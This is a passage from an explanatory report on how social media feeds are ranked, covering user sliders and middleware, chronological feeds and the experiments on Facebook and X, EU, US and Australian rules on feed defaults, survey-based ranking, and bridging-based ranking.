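Trattner proposes separating two kinds of request. "Show less" could adapt to later behaviour, while an explicit pause or removal would last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changed it. The platform would also explain how it had interpreted the request, since a reader who wants fewer disaster videos may still want the local newspaper's reports on a flood. The proposal seems right and would be easy to test. A tester could exclude a topic, watch one video about it and see whether the topic returns early. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors similarly recommend that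 feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects, but they are voluntary.

### Sliders and the case for middleware

Sliders handle the conflict differently, by letting users decide how much their behaviour should count. MySky, a feed for Bluesky, has such a slider. Jonathan Stray, lead author of the 2022 synthesis on human values, built it with Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes a settings panel that follows the stages of an ordinary recommender.

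The first group of sliders controls where posts come from. In the example shown, 30 percent of the weight goes to accounts the user follows, 20 percent to posts those accounts liked, 25 percent to authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25 percent to posts popular across the network. Raising one percentage lowers the others. Another slider sets the maximum age of posts, from a few hours to a week.

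The ranking sliders set the weights for two scores, a post's predicted engagement and an estimate of how constructive it is. In the example, "Engaging" and "Constructive" are both set to 0.5. Another slider adjusts politics. The last group sets penalties for repeated authors and topics, a re-ranking step that most platforms don't show users.

MySky is an example of middleware, meaning ranking or filtering software from an outside provider that a user can choose to run on a platform. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford University, and a group of colleagues made the best-known case for middleware in 2020 and 2021. They argued that a few companies decide what much of the public sees about politics. Fukuyama compared this power to a loaded gun left on a table, because even if today's owners use it fairly, a later owner might not.

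The group expected the usual remedies to fall short. If the government broke up Facebook, one of the pieces might grow to dominate again, because people join the network their friends use. If the government regulated content instead, it would take over the power that made the companies dangerous, and in the United States the First Amendment would block much of the regulation. Middleware would leave the networks intact but let users choose among many competing providers, such as a newspaper, a university or a religious organisation, to decide what they see. The BBC-designed feed imagined at the September 2020 workshop would be middleware of this kind.

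Daphne Keller, a lawyer at Stanford who was sympathetic to the idea, replied in 2021 with several practical problems. She asked whether outsiders could process a platform's data fast enough, how they would make money, who would pay for several companies to moderate the same posts, and what would happen to the privacy of a user's friends. Bluesky now provides some evidence on most of these questions.

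### How the objections hold up

Speed has been manageable, at least on an open network. A small university team ran Bonsai with updates every half hour, and MySky selects from millions of posts. The larger obstacle is that most mainstream platforms do not let outsiders extend them in this way, which is partly why El Malki and colleagues chose Bluesky.

Middleware poses fewer privacy problems on Bluesky than it would elsewhere, because posts there are public. On Facebook, a person may share something with 200 friends, and if one of them uses middleware, the post could reach a company that the person who shared it has never heard of. Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users in much this way, through an app that only a small fraction of them had installed. Middleware could avoid copying posts if it ran on the platform's own servers or the user's phone, but then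 the platform would have to cooperate closely with its competitors. Privacy remains the strongest objection to applying Fukuyama's proposal to private networks.

Written requests also create a privacy problem, because asking to see less about gambling or eating disorders reveals personal information more explicitly than clicks do. One Bonsai participant was sceptical because they did not know which model the system used, and another wanted the code to be open so they could check that nobody was manipulating their instructions.

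Paying for middleware is harder than building it. Bonsai sends each candidate post to a language model, so a feed with ten sources could need 1,000 judgments before it showed anything. The team chose its model partly because the university had credits for it, and they do not expect a large platform to adopt the design as it stands. Distillation, as used in CTRL-Rec, would sharply reduce this cost but would not bring in any income. Fukuyama's group suggested that platforms could share advertising revenue with providers, but providers would then also earn more by holding people's attention, the incentive middleware was supposed to weaken. Subscriptions would avoid this but limit the better feeds to people willing to pay.

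The evidence on self-made echo chambers is mixed. One Bonsai participant in effect requested one, asking for trustworthy, neutral sources but adding that a little liberal bias was fine and conservative outlets were not. Another was pleased to get articles from newspapers they did not usually follow. Carroll and colleagues' leading example of what their system could do is a request for respectful posts from a different perspective, but neither study measured how often people would make such a request unprompted.

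Fukuyama accepted that middleware would not get rid of extreme views, but thought that reducing the power of a few companies mattered more. His position is consistent, but it makes middleware mainly a remedy for concentrated power. Whether it also reduces polarization depends on which providers people choose.

Evidence from Bluesky most clearly supports the objection that few people use such controls. Bluesky users could already build feeds with tools such as Skyfeed and Graze, which rely on keywords and rules, but El Malki and colleagues describe many such customisation tools as niche. Only five of their 15 participants had used any custom feed before the study, although the team had sought people with varied experience of them. MySky's makers count more than 60,000 daily users, including people who never touch a slider. That is respectable for a feed that people have to find and select,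 but very small beside the hundreds of millions on Threads.

That last group is less of a problem for middleware than for ordinary controls, because one team's work can serve everyone who picks its feed. Reposting a Dear Algo request similarly lets one person's effort serve others. Someone who would never write rules or adjust weights might still choose a feed set up by an organisation they trust. They would have to choose only once, but most people on a large platform would probably still stay with the default feed.

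## Chronological feeds as an option and as a default

Some people who would never write a request or choose an outside provider may still switch to a chronological feed. Such a feed shows posts mainly in order of time, newest first, without personalised ranking, and usually includes only accounts the user follows. Instagram and Twitter worked this way until 2016, when they began ranking posts by predicted engagement. The idea appeals to lawmakers because they can define it in one sentence of a statute and anyone with an account can check whether a platform complies.

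### What remains when the ranking is gone

Switching to a chronological feed removes the value model and most posts from strangers. In the earlier example of three posts, the angry political post would lose the lead it got from predicted comments and shares. If the explainer on a local vote was posted ten minutes ago, it would come first. The friend's news from last night might be so far down that the user never reached it.

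A chronological feed gives more space to accounts that post more often. Suppose someone follows 50 friends who each post once a week and two news sites that each post 40 times a day. The friends supply about 7 of the day's 87 posts, or 8 percent. A ranked feed could move the friends up and show only a few posts from each site. In the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022), Aviv Ovadya, who argues for bridging-based ranking, describes chronological feeds as "recency-based recommendations" that mainly reward whoever posts most.

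The feed also depends on whom the user follows. A newcomer who follows nobody has nothing to read, so the platform has to suggest accounts, which is a form of recommendation. Platforms also still remove spam and rule-breaking posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically keep some quality filters and some rules against repetition when they test chronological feeds. Most of the evidence therefore concerns lightly filtered feeds.

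Public debate often confuses chronological feeds with two other designs. A following feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, but the platform may still rank them. A non-profiled feed is not based on a profile of the user, but it could rank posts by general popularity and include accounts the user doesn't follow.

### Time spent and the quality of posts

In the best-known test, around the 2020 US election, Guess and other academics worked with Meta to move randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a largely chronological feed. Over three months, time spent fell by an average of 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. In their 2023 paper, Guess and colleagues reported no detectable change in political attitudes or polarization,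 although the political content of the feeds had changed substantially.

The fall in time spent was too small to offset the rise in the share of untrustworthy posts. If the number of posts people saw fell in line with their time, users on the chronological feed saw about 36 percent more untrustworthy posts in total on Facebook (0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36) and about 8 percent more on Instagram.

Twitter had kept a holdout group on a chronological feed since 2016. Bandy and Lazovich reported in 2022 that these users saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day, but saw "marginally abusive" posts at a rate about 8 percent higher. If that rate is a share of the posts each person saw, their total exposure to such posts was about a third lower (0.62 × 1.08 = 0.67). Switching to a chronological feed therefore probably increased total exposure to bad material on Facebook and reduced it on Twitter, though the two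 measures of bad material differ.

These results are weaker evidence about engagement ranking than they seem, because the ordinary feeds in the comparison also used quality scores, which rank clickbait and unreliable sources lower. The rise in untrustworthy posts probably reflects the loss of those scores. A platform that ranked by engagement alone might compare much worse with a chronological feed. Losing quality scores may also explain part of the long-run fall in use. When Facebook gave a random group of users a feed that used fewer quality scores, those users were slightly more active after one month but less active after two years.

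The experiments also measured only the effects on viewers. A few users moved to a chronological feed while publishers kept writing for the ranked one. If everyone moved, publishers would have less reason to provoke comments and more reason to post constantly, and nobody has measured which change would matter more.

Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm but that engagement always declines when they get one. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, asks whether that decline is bad. It clearly hurts advertising revenue, but it could be good or bad for users. A person who spends 20 percent less time on Facebook may have escaped a habit or may have missed posts they would have valued.

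### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues only moved people away from ranking. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching people in both directions on X, formerly Twitter. X let users choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. In July 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 85 percent said they had used their assigned feed most of the time or always.

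Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. The researchers compared people who switched feeds with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switched from chronological to algorithmic | Switched from algorithmic to chronological |
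|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four results in the middle column are statistically significant, but none in the right-hand column are. Well-being did not change in either direction, and neither did affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other.

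These shifts in opinion are modest, but larger than the effects ranking changes usually have on such attitudes. For instance, 33 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 41 percent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed.

A browser extension recorded what several hundred participants would have seen in each feed. News organisations supplied 27 percent of the posts in the chronological feed and 11 percent in the algorithmic one, which contained more entertainment and more posts from political activists. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed, while the share of liberal posts was nearly the same in both, at 32 and 33 percent.

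Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the algorithm off did not reverse its effects because it had changed whom people follow. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed keeps showing posts from the accounts a person follows. The researchers checked this by comparing participants' chronological feeds, including the unused chronological feeds of people assigned to the algorithm. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts in that feed from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those assigned to the algorithm than for those who stayed. A chronological feed can therefore preserve the results of earlier recommendations.

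This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the two groups may also differ in ways nobody measured. The missing effect is probably not due to a lack of data, because about three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one. The shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, and it may not extend to other platforms or to X's later algorithms.

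If the explanation is right, letting long-standing users turn off the algorithmic feed will change their politics little within a few weeks. Starting new users on a chronological feed might have a larger effect, but the experiment can't show whether it would, because all the participants were already active users.

The 24 percent is also high compared with the share of people who use most ranking controls. X's chronological feed was simple to understand and had its own tab, which probably helps explain the difference. But the figure comes from a paid panel of active users, who may not be typical.

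### Arguments for and against

Users of a chronological feed can tell why a post is where it is, and they would notice if the platform quietly moved some political views up or down. The platform doesn't need a profile of their behaviour to order the posts, but it may still collect the data. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) notes that choosing a following feed does not, by itself, tell users what information an app gathers.

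Ovadya calls chronological feeds a "copout" because people pay attention to threats and outrage even without an algorithm, so removing engagement ranking takes away only the extra reward it gives such material. Messaging services such as WhatsApp show messages in time order, yet Ovadya sees signs of many of the same problems on them in Kenya, India and Brazil. A society could therefore become dangerously divided without engagement ranking, and a chronological feed does nothing to promote better material. Ovadya adds that letting individuals choose their own ranking will not change what politicians and journalists gain from being sensational.

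This is a good argument against treating chronological feeds as a cure for division. But they also serve the more modest purpose of letting someone who distrusts a platform's ranking avoid it without leaving their friends behind. Better ranking cannot serve that purpose, because users would still have to trust whoever designed it. They would need a chronological option under bridging-based ranking as much as they do under engagement ranking.

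Ovadya's objection applies more strongly to making a chronological feed everyone's default, since the Facebook experiment suggests that many people would then see more unreliable content. A platform could limit this increase by keeping quality scores that are the same for every viewer. The feed would no longer be in strict time order, but it still would not depend on a profile of the user.

### Europe's right to a feed without profiling

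European law allows that compromise. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. A platform that offers several ways of ranking must also let users switch between them easily at any time. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option without profiling. Neither article requires chronological order or makes the non-profiled feed the default.

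Meta offered such an option, but it was hard to find, and Facebook and Instagram went back to the profiled feed when a user closed the app or moved to another section. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, and other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam under a fast-track procedure, hoping to get the design changed before the Dutch parliamentary elections on 29 October.

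The court ruled on 2 October. Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design* that the judges did not accept that someone who moves between sections of the app is deliberately returning to the profiled feed. They said that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue". They ordered Meta to remember a Dutch user's choice across sections and sessions, and to make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible on the pages where it was not. Each day of non-compliance would cost Meta €100,000, up to €5 million.

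Meta had two weeks to comply but said the work would take at least six to twelve months. The day before the election, an appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so the order did not help the voters it was meant for. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, for all but around 4 percent of users, who had to wait until at least mid-March.

On 10 March 2026, in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Before the judgment, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the law, but only for this appeal, and it still planned to contest the finding in separate proceedings.

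The judges rejected the group's argument that a small downward arrow beside "For you" was too obscure a way to reach the other feed on Instagram's iPhone app, because they considered the arrow a familiar symbol for a menu. They did not rule on its complaint that the non-profiled version lacked essential functions, because the group had not attached a claim to it. Meta could therefore comply with the order while making that version less useful.

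According to Bits of Freedom (2026), most Dutch users can now keep a chronological feed of accounts they follow. Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but will not re-examine the facts. When Fabbri wrote on 30 July, the court had not yet ruled, and the European Commission had not officially interpreted what Article 27 requires of a platform's design. The order covers only the Netherlands, so users elsewhere in the EU may still have a feed that resets itself.

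### American states and Australia

New York and California went further for children, each passing a law in 2024 that bars platforms from giving minors a personalised feed without a parent's consent. This makes a non-personalised feed the default for minors. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state attorney general issues final rules. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged California's law, and a federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025. Instagram's new opt-out for American teenagers came from a legal settlement rather than a law, and teenagers have to choose it themselves.

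Australia's plan covers adults too. On 8 September 2026 the government published a draft law that included an initiative called "My Feed, My Way". Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and ask which default feed they wanted, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*. One option includes personalised recommendations, and the other shows posts from the friends and creators the person follows. Some reports overstated the change by describing it as a switch to chronological defaults. Rintoul's *Social media laws* reported that Anika Wells, the communications minister, said users would get a pop-up choice and the algorithm would not become opt-in by default. Most experts would have preferred an opt-in algorithm, according to Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026).

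Parliament passed the wider law, the Digital Duty of Care, on 25 November. The Senate passed it after the governing Labor Party agreed with the Greens to let social media users sue companies directly, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The opposition called the law vague and a threat to free expression. A company that breaches the duty faces a penalty of up to A$109.2 million or 5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

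No Australian feed has to change yet. The government has announced a 12-month transition for the broader duty, and the minister still has to make rules on which services must offer the choice and how the controls should work. GeekRadar points out that the government's description of the following feed doesn't specify the order of posts, so a platform could offer one that still ranks by predicted engagement. Much will also depend on what happens to people who close the pop-up without choosing, since few users ever change a default.

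## Ranking by what people say in surveys about single posts

Because so few people change a default, a platform that wants to help the rest has to improve the default. One way is to rank posts for everyone partly by the answers to item-level surveys, which ask people about single posts. Cunningham and colleagues considered these surveys one of the two most promising steps in the near term.

Five of the seven platforms at one workshop already used surveys about single posts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* nevertheless calls surveys "far from pervasive" as ranking signals, because many companies use them to gauge general sentiment rather than to optimise their feeds. Pinterest, for example, uses surveys to evaluate new models before launch. The technique is therefore fairly common among the largest platforms, but outsiders rarely know how much weight platforms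 give the answers when ranking posts.

### From a few answers to everyone's feed

The platform picks some post views at random and asks the user a short question, such as whether the post was worth their time. Random selection matters because a small minority of users produces most likes and comments, and organised groups can coordinate them. Nobody can volunteer for a random survey, so its results are harder to manipulate.

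Staff then train a model to predict the answers from information about the post, the user and the user's past behaviour. This is no different in principle from predicting a like. The prediction becomes one more term in the value model:

score = usual score + (weight of the survey × predicted chance of a positive answer)

Here is the earlier example again, with invented predictions and a survey weight of 1.5.

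| Post | Usual score | Predicted chance of "worth your time" | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry political post | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| A friend's news | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| Explainer on a local vote | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.35 |

The order reverses, and this user didn't have to press a button or write a request. But with any weight below 0.875, the angry post would stay on top, so a platform can truthfully say it ranks by surveys even if they change the ranking very little.

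Real predictions are also less extreme than these. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 1 would be perfect. If half of all answers are positive, most predictions from a well-calibrated model with that correlation fall between 0.4 and 0.6, so the platform needs a larger weight to get the same effect.

A model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with survey answers can barely predict how one person will rate one post, but it is more useful across a whole feed. If a platform showed only the tenth of posts with the highest predictions, users would rate them about 0.35 standard deviations above average, assuming that predictions and answers follow a roughly normal distribution. Several platforms also found that the same model's accuracy varied by subject, for example between cats and politics, so they might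 need to collect extra answers on subjects where it predicts poorly.

### Working with very few answers

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports how few answers surveys collect at Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video company where the researchers work. A question appears on about 0.5 percent of video views, and users click on fewer than 2 percent of those questions. That comes to under 100 answers per million views, and the behavioural data overwhelm them if one model learns from both.

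EASQ uses a small, separate set of parameters to learn from the survey answers. Behavioural data cannot alter these parameters, although the main model can use the information they hold. A further training step, adapted from a method for training chatbots on human preferences, pushes the main model towards the order that the survey part predicts users would prefer. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 percent, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 percent. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

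Kuaishou asks its question only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that they have seen enough to judge the video. This leaves out the videos people swiped away immediately, which are probably the ones they liked least. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes weighting the responses to correct for this. Weighting helps only if the company has data on how the two groups differ.

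A follow-up, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (July 2026), tested adding a correction for biased satisfaction data to EASQ. Over seven days, the correction raised retention, watch time, likes and comments, which the paper counts as measures of satisfaction. But platforms began using surveys because watch time and likes are poor measures of satisfaction, so this test is weak evidence that the correction made anyone more satisfied.

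### Results at Facebook

In an early 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. The test was short and the figure comes from internal documents, but the effect is large for a question that doesn't mention accuracy.

The newer deployment is on Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Meta asks randomly chosen users how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. When its older rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, the user agreed only 48.3 percent of the time. A model that predicts the survey answers raised this to 63.2 percent. Reels now gives a modest boost to videos with high predicted ratings and moves those with low ones down.

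In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ratings fell by 6.8 percent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 percent, which suggests that using surveys need not reduce activity on a platform. The better ratings are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem, because Meta trained the model on the same kind of question it used to judge the result. Rule-breaking content, a more independent measure, fell by only 0.34 percent.

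### Choosing the question

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answers. Participants in the 2024 workshop had often gotten very different answers when they asked whether a post made the user angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube dealt with this by making most of its options superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

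A company also has commercial reasons to prefer some survey questions over others. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) explains that company leaders would generally give up a lot of engagement to get more daily users. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, while others did not, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of such a correlation.

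Meta staff have since published some. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, tested a question designed to predict retention, which asks how likely the user is to come back to the platform for similar posts. The researchers collected 63,708 answers across 18 countries and ran two other surveys separately for comparison. They then checked whether a person's answer improved a model's prediction of whether that person would come back the next day.

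| Answer added to the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for more posts like this | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the new question made a significant difference. The team then trained a model to predict answers to it, boosted videos with a predicted chance above 0.76 and demoted those below 0.38. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, while "Not interested" clicks fell by 2.6 percent and reported content by 1.4 percent. Users probably gained more from those reductions than Meta gained from the extra sessions.

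This question measures habit as well as value. Someone trying to give up gambling might honestly answer that they are very likely to come back for more betting videos. If asked whether they were glad to have watched, the same person might say no. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that a next-day measure and a 14-day test cannot show whether users benefit in the longer run.

The poor result for "worth your time" in that table is a weak reason for a company to drop the question, which was behind the 12 percent fall in misinformation. The question about interests did no better there, yet Meta reports that every use of its interest model in the Reels ranking improved retention. Both results can be true, because one rating of one video only weakly predicts whether a person will return tomorrow, while a model built on many ratings changes every video that person sees.

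Staff can also try out wordings until they find an innocuous question that justifies a controversial decision. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Checking a new question against a known problem is ordinary survey practice, and it can help a company reduce misinformation. But the company misleads people if it presents the result as simply what users asked for. Publishing the rejected wordings along with the chosen one would let outsiders judge the choice. Using the standard questions that the September 2020 workshop proposed would also leave companies less room to pick a convenient wording.

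### What Twitter users said they wanted

So far, companies have run these tests on their own products and chosen which figures to report. The best independent evidence comes from Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they collected tweets from 806 American Twitter users, taking the first ten in each person's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts that person followed. Participants then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

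The engagement feed's tweets were angrier than the chronological feed's by 0.47 standard deviations and showed more hostility between political sides by 0.24. Readers found such hostility in 11.6 percent of the engagement feed's tweets and 8.5 percent of the chronological feed's, according to the supplement to Milli and colleagues' preprint. Participants slightly preferred the engagement feed's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted its political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18.

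The researchers then used the answers to build a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest out of about 20. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed. But nearly all of the fall in hostility and partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the engagement feed. Readers' feelings about either side after reading the tweets did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

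Ranking by stated preferences could therefore make a feed more pleasant while showing people less of what the other side thinks. The study doesn't show how large this effect would be on a real platform. There were only 20 tweets to choose from, about half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to promote. About three quarters of the participants leaned left. The researchers also ranked by people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to rely on weak predictions of those answers, so both the benefit and the side effect would probably be smaller.

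People may also say what they think they should say. Economists usually trust behaviour over stated preferences for this reason, and the Netflix engineer had the same worry about viewers who ask for documentaries and watch crime shows. The Twitter answers are fairly reassuring, because someone trying to look good to a researcher would be unlikely to ask for fewer opposing views and keep the insults aimed at opponents. People also find it harder to idealise their tastes when judging a specific post than when describing those tastes in general. Embarrassment probably still distorts answers about gossip or gambling. But platforms use survey predictions alongside engagement, so a person's habits still count when they describe the tastes they wish they had.

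Behaviour can also mislead. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American X users with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. For posts that the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15, and the mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans. The researchers suspect that replies contribute to the mismatch, because people often reply in order to argue and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, but they have not tested this causally. If they are right, surveys would help most with posts that provoke replies, since they could separate the arguments people enjoyed from those they would rather have missed.

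Surveys alone could not fix the loss of opposing views, because many participants did not want to see them. Milli and colleagues tried a small change to their third feed: when a reader had rated several tweets equally, they ranked those with less hostility between political sides higher, instead of ordering them at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing readers' exposure to their own side. The researchers had to decide, however, that such hostility was worth reducing even where readers had said they were happy to see it.

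## Arguments for and against rewarding agreement across divides

Bridging-based ranking aims to improve relations between opposing groups, even when users haven't asked for this. *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) defines it as ranking that rewards behaviour that bridges divides. If two articles about immigration could appear in someone's Twitter feed, one likely to deepen the division between opposing sides and one likely to help them understand each other, a bridging system would favour the second. An engagement-based system would favour whichever kept people on the app longer, probably the divisive one.

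Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, a doctoral student at King's College London, later defined the goal more broadly as greater mutual understanding and trust across divides, with room for productive conflict as well as cooperation. By this definition, a system is bridging only to the extent that it achieves that goal.

They also argue that every system for allocating attention already rewards or punishes division. People can turn attention into money, status and votes, so they have a reason to make more of whatever a system ranks highest. A chronological feed rewards those who post most, and a feed ranked by engagement rewards those who provoke. A platform therefore can't escape responsibility by leaving its ranking alone, but it doesn't follow that bridging is the right thing to reward.

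### Three aims that people often confuse

A feed can be designed to show people more posts from the other side, to find posts that both sides approve of, or to improve how the groups regard each other. The third is the goal in the definition above. A feed can achieve any of these without the others. A left-wing user who sees more right-wing posts may become more hostile. Both sides may enjoy a puppy video without thinking any better of each other. A frank account of why someone opposes abortion may help readers who disagree understand that person, but get few likes from them.

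Most existing systems try to improve relations across divides by ranking items by diverse engagement, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls "diverse approval". They use approval from both sides as a proxy for understanding, much as clicks are used as a proxy for value, and it can fail in similar ways.

The best evidence that exposure to the other side need not improve relations comes from a Facebook experiment. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 with 23,377 American adults, as part of the same collaboration with Meta that tested chronological feeds. An internal Facebook classifier estimated each person's political leaning. For a random half of the participants, Facebook then lowered the rank of everything from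 friends, pages and groups that shared their leaning, including non-political posts.

| Source of the posts people saw | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Leaning the other way | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Uncivil posts fell from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of what people saw, and posts from repeat sources of misinformation fell from 0.76 to 0.55 percent. But the researchers found no measurable change in any of the eight attitudes they had chosen in advance, which included affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all eight, and seven of the estimates were no larger than 0.03.

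This is strong evidence about a large change in sources, but weaker evidence about exposure to opposing arguments. Participants saw about 255 posts a day, so the change gave them roughly 16 more from sources leaning the other way. Only about 7 percent of what the median American user saw was political, so at that rate the change added about one political post a day from those sources, during an election that people were also following on television and discussing with friends.

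The experiment also didn't test bridging. Facebook demoted posts because of who had shared them, regardless of whether they were hostile or both sides liked them. Ovadya warns against pushing the other side's posts at people, citing a 2018 study by Bail and others that found this can increase polarization.

### The incentive argument

Ovadya's main argument is about the people who make posts. It has four steps, although the last often goes unstated:

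1. Ranking by engagement gives hostile and sensational posts extra attention.
2. Politicians, journalists and other creators adapt what they make to what gets attention.
3. If platforms rewarded bridging, creators would therefore make more posts that bridge and fewer that divide.
4. Seeing those posts would improve how groups regard each other.

There is good evidence that engagement ranking favours hostility, at least on Twitter. Milli and colleagues found more anger and hostility in Twitter's engagement-ranked feed than in its chronological feed. They also found that the engagement-ranked tweets made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Ovadya acknowledges that researchers disagree about how much recommenders contribute to division overall.

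It is also fairly clear that creators respond to rewards, though much of the evidence is anecdotal. After YouTube switched its main measure of success from views to watch time in 2012, people began making longer videos. Publishers' complaints to Meta about its incentives are also anecdotal evidence of this.

There is much less evidence that changing the reward would make people behave less divisively. The closest evidence comes from Community Notes, the feature that lets users of X write corrections to posts and rate one another's corrections. On 28 February 2022, X, then called Twitter, stopped choosing notes by majority vote and began favouring notes approved by people who usually disagreed. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the change. A measure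 of how cleanly contributors split into two camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, and the same pattern appeared among people who had contributed in both periods.

But the share of negative interactions between contributors also rose, from 32 to 39 percent. Bertani and colleagues suggest this happened because new contributors have to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual consensus. It is easier to point out a flaw in a note than to confirm that its sources support it. Independent evaluators scored the later notes higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

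A before-and-after comparison can't establish that the new rule caused any of this, particularly because Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine four days earlier. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found that notes about Ukraine and Russia divide raters about as much by what appears to be trust in institutions as by left and right. A wave of notes about the war could therefore have blurred the left-right divide without any change in incentives. Volunteer fact-checkers may also respond to incentives differently from a politician whose supporters enjoy attacks on the other party.

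The final step, from better posts to better relations, is also uncertain. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tests it more directly than the Facebook experiment did, but neither can test the full argument. Like the experiments with chronological feeds, they change what some users see but not what creators gain by posting. This is a fair reason not to treat Nyhan and colleagues' result as a refutation of bridging. However, the most important claim for bridging will remain largely a prediction until a platform changes the ranking for everyone, or at least for a whole country.

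### Protest and the status quo

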